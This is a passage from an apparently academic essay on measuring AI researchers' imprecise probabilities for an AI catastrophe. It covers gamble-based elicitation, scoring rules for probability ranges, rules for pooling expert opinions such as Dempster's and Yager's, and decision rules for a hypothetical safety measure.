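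A bigger difficulty is that every student had to choose. The model behind the method assumes that a person with a wide range still knows which of two tickets she prefers, because α determines her preference. But B is sometimes undecided between a ticket on E and a ticket on red, and the search then has no rule for what to offer next. The survey could make B pick one and repeat the question later, but if B often switched, the final urn would depend partly on chance.

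The method also requires α to be the same for the urn and for E. Abdellaoui and colleagues defend this by treating α as a matter of taste, like a person's attitude to money, which economists usually assume is the same across bets. But an AI researcher may be more comfortable with uncertainty in her own field than with uncertainty about the balls in an urn. Suppose B's α is 0.7 for E and 0.9 for urns. The matching urn then has a range of 6.5% to 15.5%. The midpoint is still right, but the range is half as wide as B's real one. To check for this, the survey could run the same search on a question about AI that will have an answer within a year, though nobody would know B's true range for that question either.

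### Rewarding a single probability

Careful questions don't help if researchers have no reason to answer them honestly. For single probabilities, the standard solution is a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecaster based on her report and on what happens. The rule is proper if she expects no other report to score better than her real probability, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse.

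The best-known example is the Brier score. If she reports q, she loses 100(1 − q)² points if the event happens and 100q² if it doesn't. When her real probability is p, the loss she expects is

$$100\,p(1-p) + 100\,(q-p)^2$$

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports q = p. If her real probability is 5%, she expects to lose 4.75 points by reporting 5% and 5 points by reporting either 0% or 10%. De Finetti turned from bets to this kind of score partly because it involves no opponent who might know more than the forecaster does.

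The Brier score fails for human extinction because nobody can impose the penalty afterward. The only loss a researcher will notice is 100q², where q is the probability she reports, and this is smallest when she reports 0%. The score also gives her little reason to be careful with small probabilities. If she believes the risk is 0.1%, reporting 1% adds less than a hundredth of a point to her expected loss.

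### Why ranges have no equivalent rule

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for probability ranges can't be strictly proper if its score is a single number that varies continuously with the report. The reason is easiest to see by applying the Brier score to B's range.

Suppose B reports a range of 2% to 20%. For an honest report to be B's best choice, the range must score at least as well as any other report, whichever probability in the range we use to judge it. If we use 2%, the range must do at least as well as a report of exactly 2%, so its expected loss can be at most 1.96. If we use 20%, its expected loss can be at most 16. The expected loss is linear in the probability, so at 11%, halfway between them, it is at most 8.98. But a colleague who believes exactly 11% expects to lose 9.79 if she says so, so she would do better to claim B's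 range.

We could make the score for ranges harsher to stop her from doing this. Suppose B receives the average of the losses for reporting 2% and 20%:

| Report | Loss if E | Loss if not E |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 80.02 | 2.02 |
| 11% | 79.21 | 1.21 |

Now B loses 0.81 points less by reporting exactly 11%, whether or not E happens. If the score for ranges is generous, people with exact opinions have a reason to report ranges, and if it is harsh, B has a reason to invent a number. No compromise avoids both problems, because for every strictly proper score the expected loss from honesty follows a curve, while the expected loss from a reported range follows a straight line. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that any rule that makes honesty best under every probability in the range must give all reports the same score.

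Some philosophers see a problem here for imprecise probabilities themselves. James Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that sets of probabilities model belief better than single ones. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general form of the 2012 theorem to argue that he can't hold both views. This is a serious difficulty for Joyce, but B doesn't have to justify a range by its accuracy. B can instead point out that the evidence doesn't favour 5% over 10%. The theorem does show that B can't expect a single score to reward a range the way it rewards an exact answer.

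### Telling the forecaster how her range will be used

Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding a decision-maker, such as a government, who tells B in advance what rule it will use to choose an action from a range of probabilities. The government might average the probabilities in the range or prepare for the worst one. B reports a range, the government applies its rule, and B receives a fixed fee plus a share of the action's payoff.

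With an announced rule, B can't gain by lying, but lying may not reduce B's payment either. If the government averages the two ends of the range, then "2% to 20%" and "exactly 11%" lead to the same action and the same payment. A rule respects unanimity if the government takes an action whenever every probability in the range favours it. Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of payment can't be strictly proper for ranges under any announced rule that respects unanimity.

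Their solution is to choose the rule at random after B has reported. When reporting, B knows only that the government will divide the weight between the lower and upper ends of the range, and that every division is possible. A simple version pays B according to the Brier score. If the draw puts a quarter of the weight on the lower end, the government treats B's report as 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 20% = 15.5%, and B judges the result using the same weights. Only reporting the true range avoids an extra loss at every weight. If B had reported exactly 11% instead, B would lose nothing extra when the weights were equal, but 0.81 points when all the weight fell on one end. The average extra loss would be 0.27 points if all weights were equally likely.

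This makes honesty the best policy only if B adopts whatever weights the government draws when judging a report. If B always used the middle of the range instead, B would expect to do best by reporting exactly 11%. Singh and colleagues argue that B needs outside help because B's own range gives no way to compare the reports, which fairly describes someone who is truly undecided. But this is still an assumption about how B thinks, and paying B doesn't ensure that it holds.

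The government's decision also has to be finely graded. For example, a safety budget could rise a little with every increase in the probability of E, so that each probability leads to a different action. If the government only decides whether to adopt a single safety measure, many ranges lead to the same choice and pay B the same amount. Most surveys of AI researchers aren't tied to any particular decision-maker. Whatever the rule, B's payment depends on whether E happens by 2050.

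### Paying for predictions of other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring removes the wait for an outcome by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which the organisers know as soon as the answers are in. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can settle in time or at all. The hope is that people predicting the answers of a careful, well-informed group will work out what the evidence supports, because they expect the group to do the same.

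A survey about E could ask respondents to predict what share of them will buy a ticket at 5, sell one at 5 or say they are undecided. The organizers could score these predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule and pay respondents within weeks, without waiting to see whether E happens. This would give researchers a reason to think hard about their colleagues' arguments, and they might worry less about being quoted because they would be predicting other people's answers.

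But paying researchers to predict the median answer gives them no reason to reveal their own opinions. A researcher who gives E a probability of 30% but expects a median of 10% earns most by predicting 10%. If everyone remembers the same published median, they can all predict it correctly without considering the evidence. The best prediction also depends heavily on whose answers they are predicting. In Rosenberg and colleagues' debate, the worried participants and the sceptics stayed so far apart that a forecaster would need a very different prediction for each group.

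Predictions about other people cannot replace B's range either. B may be confident that a third of respondents will buy at 5 and still be undecided about buying. Abdellaoui and colleagues criticise a method by Qiu and Weitzel that assumes a person's beliefs about other people's urn answers match her uncertainty about her own. In a divided field, this method would count disagreement between researchers as indecision within each of them.

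For E, it therefore seems best to pay everyone the same fee whatever they answer about the gambles, and to offer a separate prize for predicting the results. The predictions should come last, so that B decides whether to buy at 5 before thinking about what others will do.

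## Combining researchers who disagree, and using the result

Once a survey has bounds for each researcher, readers will want one result for the group. The gambles distinguish how much researchers disagree with each other from how undecided each of them is, but a group result can easily mix the two up.

B has a sceptical colleague, A, and a worried one, C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that further questions have put B's bounds at exactly 2% and 20%.

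| Researcher | Buys a ticket on E at | Sells a ticket on E at | Range for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 or less | 1 or more | 0.1% to 1% |
| B | 2 or less | 20 or more | 2% to 20% |
| C | 25 or less | 60 or more | 25% to 60% |

No probability falls in more than one of the three ranges, because A's upper bound is below B's lower bound and B's upper bound is below C's lower bound.

### Five ways to get one range

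| Rule | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Keep the probabilities that everyone allows | none |
| Take the smallest range that covers everyone | 0.1% to 60% |
| Average the lower bounds and the upper bounds | 9% to 27% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds at each bound | 1.9% to 13.5% |
| Take the median lower bound and the median upper bound | 2% to 20% |

The covering range shows which trades all three researchers accept, such as buying at 0.1 and selling at 60. The overlap treats the group as one person who accepts every trade that any member accepts. Here that person would buy at 25 and sell at 1, so there is no overlap.

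*Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) also requires that the opinions refer to the same context. If A assumes that governments will regulate AI strictly and C assumes that they won't, they are answering different questions, and no rule can combine their ranges.

Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, also notes that the overlap rule fails when experts conflict, and proposes a model of how far to trust each expert. Destercke and Antoine discuss a compromise that finds the largest subgroups whose members share some probability, takes the overlap within each subgroup, and reports all the overlaps. If a fourth researcher had a range of 15% to 30%, she would overlap with B from 15% to 20% and with C from 25% to 30%, and A would be in a subgroup of one. With only A, B and C, every subgroup has one member, so the method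 returns the three original ranges.

The average range, 9% to 27%, doesn't represent any of the researchers' views. A would sell a ticket at every price in that range, and C would pay most of those prices for one. The medians give B's range, and would still do so if A moved to 0% and C to 100%.

### A bookmaker's profit

A bookmaker can buy a ticket from A at 1 and sell one to C at 25:

| | Result if E | Result if not E |
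|---|---|---|
| A sells a ticket at 1 | −99 | +1 |
| C buys a ticket at 25 | +75 | −25 |
| A and C together | −24 | −24 |

Coherence only requires each person's own answers to be consistent. One person who accepted both trades would be contradicting herself, but A and C are two people. A gives E a probability of at most 1%, so she doesn't expect to lose by selling at 1. C gives it at least 25%, so she doesn't expect to lose by buying at 25. One of them will gain. Together they lose 24 only because they traded through a bookmaker. If C had bought the ticket directly from A at 10, both would have got a better price and the bookmaker would have earned nothing.

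Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, considers what happens if such experts keep betting with each other. As their bets accumulate, each has more to lose and demands better terms, so their prices converge even if neither changes her mind about the event. In his example, one expert starts with a range of 20% to 30% and the other with 40% to 50%. The second can tolerate twice as much financial risk, and they settle at 36.5%.

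The same calculation gives 5.5% for A and C if they can tolerate equal risk, 9.4% if C can tolerate twice as much as A, and 3.1% if A can tolerate twice as much as C. B would be undecided at all three prices and stay out of the market. So the price A and C settle on depends partly on who can afford to lose money, which is not evidence about E. They would also need to bet thousands of dollars to reach that price, so their prices would not move in a survey that offers tickets worth 100 cents.

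In another method, from Nau, each expert has a fixed sum to lose and states how much of it she would risk at each price. Suppose A, B and C each have 100 to lose and would risk all of it at their bounds. A can then sell 1.01 tickets at 1, and B can sell 1.25 tickets at 20. The bookmaker buys all of these for 26, sells the same number to C for 56.5, and keeps about 30. This profit is 10% of the experts' combined 300, and it measures how strongly their opinions conflict. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit would be zero if some probability fitted all three ranges. If there were no limit on the stakes, the bookmaker would trade only with A and C, and B's opinion would make no difference.

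*The aggregation of imprecise probabilities*, the 2002 version of the paper, recommends this method for small groups of experts and a few ambiguous events. A survey of AI risk could use it for a panel of ten, but it would be a lot to ask of a thousand respondents.

### What each rule keeps and breaks

It seems reasonable to expect three properties from any rule for combining opinions:

- Unanimity: if everyone holds the same opinion, the group holds it too.
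- External Bayesianity: if everyone learns the same evidence and agrees on how strongly it supports each outcome, it makes no difference whether they update their opinions before or after combining them.
- Marginalisation: the group's probability for E doesn't depend on whether the survey divides E into smaller outcomes, such as extinction and a catastrophe with survivors.

The geometric mean satisfies both unanimity and external Bayesianity, so the theorem Nau cites, that no rule for exact probabilities can satisfy both, is too strong. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, report Nau's later, more careful claim that none of the standard rules for exact probabilities has all three properties.

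Averaging violates external Bayesianity, the requirement that a group get the same result whether its members update on shared evidence before or after combining their probabilities. Suppose a new experiment gives a result that A, B and C all consider three times as likely if E is going to happen as if it isn't. Each of them multiplies the odds of E by three. If they update first and average afterwards, the group's range is 19% to 43%. If they average first and update afterwards, it's 23% to 53%.

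The geometric mean doesn't preserve marginalisation, so the combined probability of an event can depend on whether the survey splits that event into parts. Suppose two researchers both give E exactly 10%. One puts 9% on extinction and 1% on a catastrophe with survivors, and the other does the reverse. The geometric mean is 3% for each kind of catastrophe and 90% for neither. These add up to 96%, and scaling them up to 100% gives E a probability of 6.25%. If the survey had asked only about E, the result would have been 10%.

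Medians can fail more seriously when a survey asks about several events. Suppose three researchers have these exact probabilities:

| | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| A colleague | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| Another colleague | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Median | 8% | 9% | 10% |

Each researcher's probabilities are consistent, but the medians aren't, since the first two should add up to the third. Someone who used the medians as prices would buy tickets on the two kinds of catastrophe for 17, sell a ticket on E for 10, and lose 7 in every outcome. Averages don't have this problem, and in this example they are 5.7%, 6.3% and 12%.

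The covering range has all three properties. For example, the range after the experiment is 0.3% to 82% whether A, B and C update before or after combining their opinions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove the general result for people with exact probabilities. They suggest the same rule for people with ranges but leave the details to later work. For a single event like E, it's easy to check that the properties still hold.

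| Rule | Unanimity | External Bayesianity | Marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | keeps | keeps, if there is an overlap | breaks |
| Covering range | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Average of the bounds | keeps | breaks | keeps |
| Geometric mean of the odds | keeps | keeps | breaks |
| Medians | keeps | keeps for E alone | keeps, but prices for different events can conflict |

In a 1982 report, Walley had already used results of this kind to argue for imprecise group opinions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend his argument to groups whose members all have exact probabilities. Like Levi, they distinguish between the common ground a group starts its inquiry with and the agreement it may reach at the end. If the group adopts a single number at the start, it settles its dispute without investigating it.

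Even by formal standards, the covering range has a flaw, because it can connect events that every researcher considers independent. Suppose one researcher gives E and a large earthquake in Japan a probability of 10% each, another gives them 50% each, and both consider the two events independent. The covering range includes the average of their opinions, which gives each event a 30% chance and both together 13%. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 9%, so the average treats E and the earthquake as connected. Listing the two opinions without the mixtures between them avoids the problem.

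Nau's objection is more practical. The covering range can only grow as more people join, and it reflects only the least informative opinions. The overlap can only shrink, and neither rule can give more weight to better-informed people. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that more people should have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by averaging. This is a good answer for three colleagues planning research together. It is much less useful for a survey, because one respondent who is certain of E and another who is certain against it make the range 0% to 100%, whatever the other thousand think.

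More recent work has added to the list of desirable properties. *A comparative analysis of aggregation rules for coherent lower previsions* (Miranda, Salamanca and Montes, 2025) compares six rules on twenty criteria. *On the closure of aggregation rules for imprecise probabilities* (Miranda and Montes, 2025) examines when a combined opinion has the same mathematical form as the individual ones, which matters for publishing a survey's individual and combined results in one format.

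### Publishing the shares at each price

A survey doesn't have to choose any of these rules. It can report how many respondents buy, sell or do neither at each price. On the nine-price grid, A, B and C give the following results:

| Price | Buy | Undecided | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C | | |
| 0.2 | B, C | A | |
| 0.5 | B, C | A | |
| 1 | B, C | | A |
| 2 | B, C | | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |
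| 10 | C | B | A |
| 20 | C | | A, B |
| 50 | | C | A, B |

With hundreds of respondents, the columns become three curves showing the percentages who buy, sell or are undecided, which add up to 100% at every price. Researchers disagree at prices where many buy and many others sell. A large undecided percentage means that many researchers lack a settled opinion at that price.

Three people who each have a range of 0.1% to 60% would have the same covering range as A, B and C. But all three would be undecided at every price from 0.2 to 50, and no bookmaker could profit from them. A third group, with exact probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 60%, would also have the same covering range, but its members would be undecided at almost no price. The curves immediately show the differences between these groups.

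They also contain most of the other summaries. The median lower bound is the highest price at which at least half of respondents buy, and the median upper bound is the lowest price at which at least half sell. On an evenly spaced price axis, the area under the "undecided" curve is the average width of people's ranges. For A, B and C this is 18 points, the same as the width of their averaged range, 9% to 27%. So the width of an averaged range measures how undecided people are, but not how far apart their ranges are.

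Instead of the covering range, a survey could report the highest price at which 90% of people buy and the lowest at which 90% sell. A few extreme answers would then have little effect.

The curves lose some information. If 30% buy at 2 and 30% are undecided at 10, a reader can't tell whether these are the same people. A chart with one dot per respondent, plotting her lower bound against her upper bound, would show this. The survey should also split the middle curve into people who are undecided and people who firmly reject both trades, and report separately how many objected to betting or left the question blank.

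### Certainty, ignorance and the die with hidden faces

A recent proposal for AI risk collects similar information without bets. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers ask experts not only for the usual probability, but also how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance, so each expert's opinion becomes three numbers that add up to one.

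His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your certainty of rolling a star is 1/6, your certainty of not rolling one is 2/6, and your ignorance is 3/6. Belief is the certainty in favour, here 1/6, and Plausibility is 1 minus the certainty against, here 4/6. Both terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence.

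For one person and one event, this is the same information as a buying price and a selling price. B's triplet for E would be 0.02 for, 0.80 against and 0.18 ignorance, with a Belief of 2% and a Plausibility of 20%. The gambles give the numbers a definite meaning, whereas people may understand "how certain are you?" in several ways.

Lohn also converts a triplet into a single probability by dividing the certainty in favour by the sum of the two certainties. For the die this gives 1/3, which is sensible if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. For B it gives 2.4%, near the bottom of B's range. The formula assumes that what B doesn't know about AI would split for and against in the same ratio as what B does know, and nothing in B's answers supports that.

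A better idea in the brief is that people with very different probabilities may disagree less than they seem to. Lohn considers a group of sceptics at 0.1% and a worried group at 25%. Both could have a Belief of only 0.05%, if the sceptics' ignorance were 50% and the worried group's 99.8%. They would then agree on the case for catastrophe and differ on the case against it. Gambles could test this. With those triplets, the sceptics would sell a ticket only at about 50 or more, and the worried group would buy one only at 0.05 or less, so a bookmaker couldn't profit by buying from the sceptics and selling to the worried group. If their probabilities were exact, the bookmaker would make 24.9 per ticket.

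### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who give a catastrophe 15% and 20% and have no ignorance. Both rules begin by multiplying their certainties:

| | Expert at 20%: for (0.20) | Expert at 20%: against (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 15%: for (0.15) | 0.03, agree | 0.12, conflict |
| Expert at 15%: against (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agree |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the certainty of catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. There is no ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

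Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability, especially after combining experts who conflict. They are bounds for a single triplet like B's, and can also be bounds after combining experts who don't conflict. Suppose the two experts have certainties of 0.15 and 0.20 for catastrophe, none against, and are ignorant about the rest. Their combined Belief is 0.32. We can think of them as witnesses who both predict a catastrophe, one with a 15% chance of being reliable and the other with a 20% chance. If their reliability is independent, the chance that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.32.

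This interpretation fails for the experts who give 15% and 20% with no ignorance. Under Dempster's rule, the group would sell a ticket at 5, although both experts think it is worth at least 15. The rule changes the probability even when the experts agree. Two experts who both give exactly 20% get a combined probability of 5.9%, and ten get less than one in a million.

The reason is that Dempster's rule treats each expert as a source of independent evidence and in effect starts from a probability of 50%. An answer of 20% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, and a second answer of 20% counts as further evidence against it. If the experts had started from 10% instead, their answers of 15% and 20% would both be evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would combine them to 28%. If they had read the same papers and judged them differently, a result between 15% and 20% would make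 more sense. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is the geometric mean again and gives 17%. A survey of AI researchers is closer to this second case, because they read many of the same papers.

Yager's range of 3% to 32% implies ignorance that neither expert has, though it looks more cautious. Its width doesn't measure their disagreement either, because two experts who both say 20% have a conflict of 0.32, which is more than the 0.29 between the experts at 15% and 20%. Experts who agree completely about the odds still conflict because each allows for both outcomes.

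Dempster's rule gives a combined range of 0.09% to 0.16% for A, B and C, because A's near-certainty that E won't happen outweighs B's and C's views. Yager's rule gives 0.06% to 27%. Lohn concedes that the variety of rules and the strange results they can produce are an important shortcoming. His two extra questions are still worth asking because they don't depend on how anyone combines the answers.

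### What external Bayesianity means

In the brief, Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging because it is externally Bayesian, which he explains as meaning that the order in which experts are combined doesn't matter. Under the standard definition, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana give, a pooling method is externally Bayesian if combining opinions and then learning evidence gives the same result as learning the evidence first. Logarithmic pooling has this property and averaging doesn't, so Lohn's preference is justified, though his explanation of the term isn't.

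The property he describes doesn't hold for logarithmic pooling with equal weights, because the expert added last gets half the weight. If we pool experts at 15% and 20% and then add one at 60%, the result is 36%. If we pool the experts at 20% and 60% first and then add the one at 15%, it's 25%.

Lohn's appendix describes a narrower test, in which two experts each combine with a third before combining with each other. Logarithmic pooling and averaging both pass this test, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other. Logarithmic pooling gives 36% again, and averaging gives 38.75% either way. Only Dempster's rule always gives the same result regardless of the order of the experts.

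### From ranges to a decision

Suppose E would cause a loss of 100, and a government can adopt a safety measure that costs 5 and halves the chance of E. If the probability of E is p without the measure, adopting it reduces the expected loss by 50p, so it's worth adopting when p is above 10%.

| Researcher | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Gain from adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
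| A | 0.1 to 1 | 5.05 to 5.5 | −4.95 to −4.5 |
| B | 2 to 20 | 6 to 15 | −4 to +5 |
| C | 25 to 60 | 17.5 to 35 | +7.5 to +25 |

Every probability in A's range favours rejecting the measure, and every probability in C's range favours adopting it. B's range includes some of each, so it doesn't settle the question. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for such cases.

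Interval dominance rejects an option only if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst. This rule is often too weak. C's expected losses with and without the measure overlap between 25 and 35, so the rule can't recommend the measure to C, even though the measure is better at every probability C allows. Maximality compares the options at the same probability and rejects one if another is better at every probability in the range. It gives the expected answers for A and C and allows B to do either.

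E-admissibility keeps an option only if it's the best one for at least one probability in the range. With two options it agrees with maximality here, but with three the rules can give different results. Suppose a milder measure costs 2.7 and prevents a quarter of the risk. It beats doing nothing if p is above 10.8%, and beats the full measure if p is below 9.2%. Neither doing nothing nor the full measure is better than the milder measure throughout B's range, so maximality keeps it. But no probability makes it the best of the three, so E-admissibility rejects it.

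To reach a decision for B, we need a rule that chooses between the remaining options. Γ-maximin compares worst cases. B's worst expected loss is 20 without the measure and 15 with it, so under this rule B adopts the measure. Γ-maximax compares best cases. B's best expected loss is 2 without the measure and 6 with it, so under this rule B rejects it. Both rules give an answer even to someone who knows nothing, and Troffaes counts this against them unless the person cares only about the worst or the best case.

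The worst-case rule also has an odd effect because it uses only the upper bound. A government following it would adopt the measure if a researcher's range were 0% to 11%, but reject it if the researcher were sure that the probability was 9.9%. The government may accept this for the sake of caution, but it should remember that the measure could have a bad worst case too, for example if it delayed an important medical treatment.

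These rules assume that the decision doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes, but a safety measure does affect the probability of E. To satisfy the assumption, we can divide E into the catastrophes that the measure would prevent and those it wouldn't, and assign half of E's probability to each group. The decision then changes only the losses.

Another problem is that B's prices are for E in whatever future comes about, including one where the government adopts the measure, but the table should use the probability of E without it. A survey could offer a ticket that is cancelled, with a full refund, if the government adopts the measure. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a government that never adopts the measure may have had good reason to think that AI was safe.

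How we combine A, B and C can also determine whether the group adopts the measure. Dempster's rule puts E well below 10%, so the group would reject it. The covering range, the averages and the medians all leave the choice unsettled, and the group would then adopt the measure if it compared worst cases. A government that sees the results before choosing its rule can therefore pick one that supports what it already wanted.

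The curves make this harder to hide. The measure breaks even at a probability of 10%, so the answers at a price of 10 show directly who supports it. C buys, A sells and B is undecided. If the measure cost 1 instead of 5, the relevant price would be 2, and only A would sell while B and C would buy.
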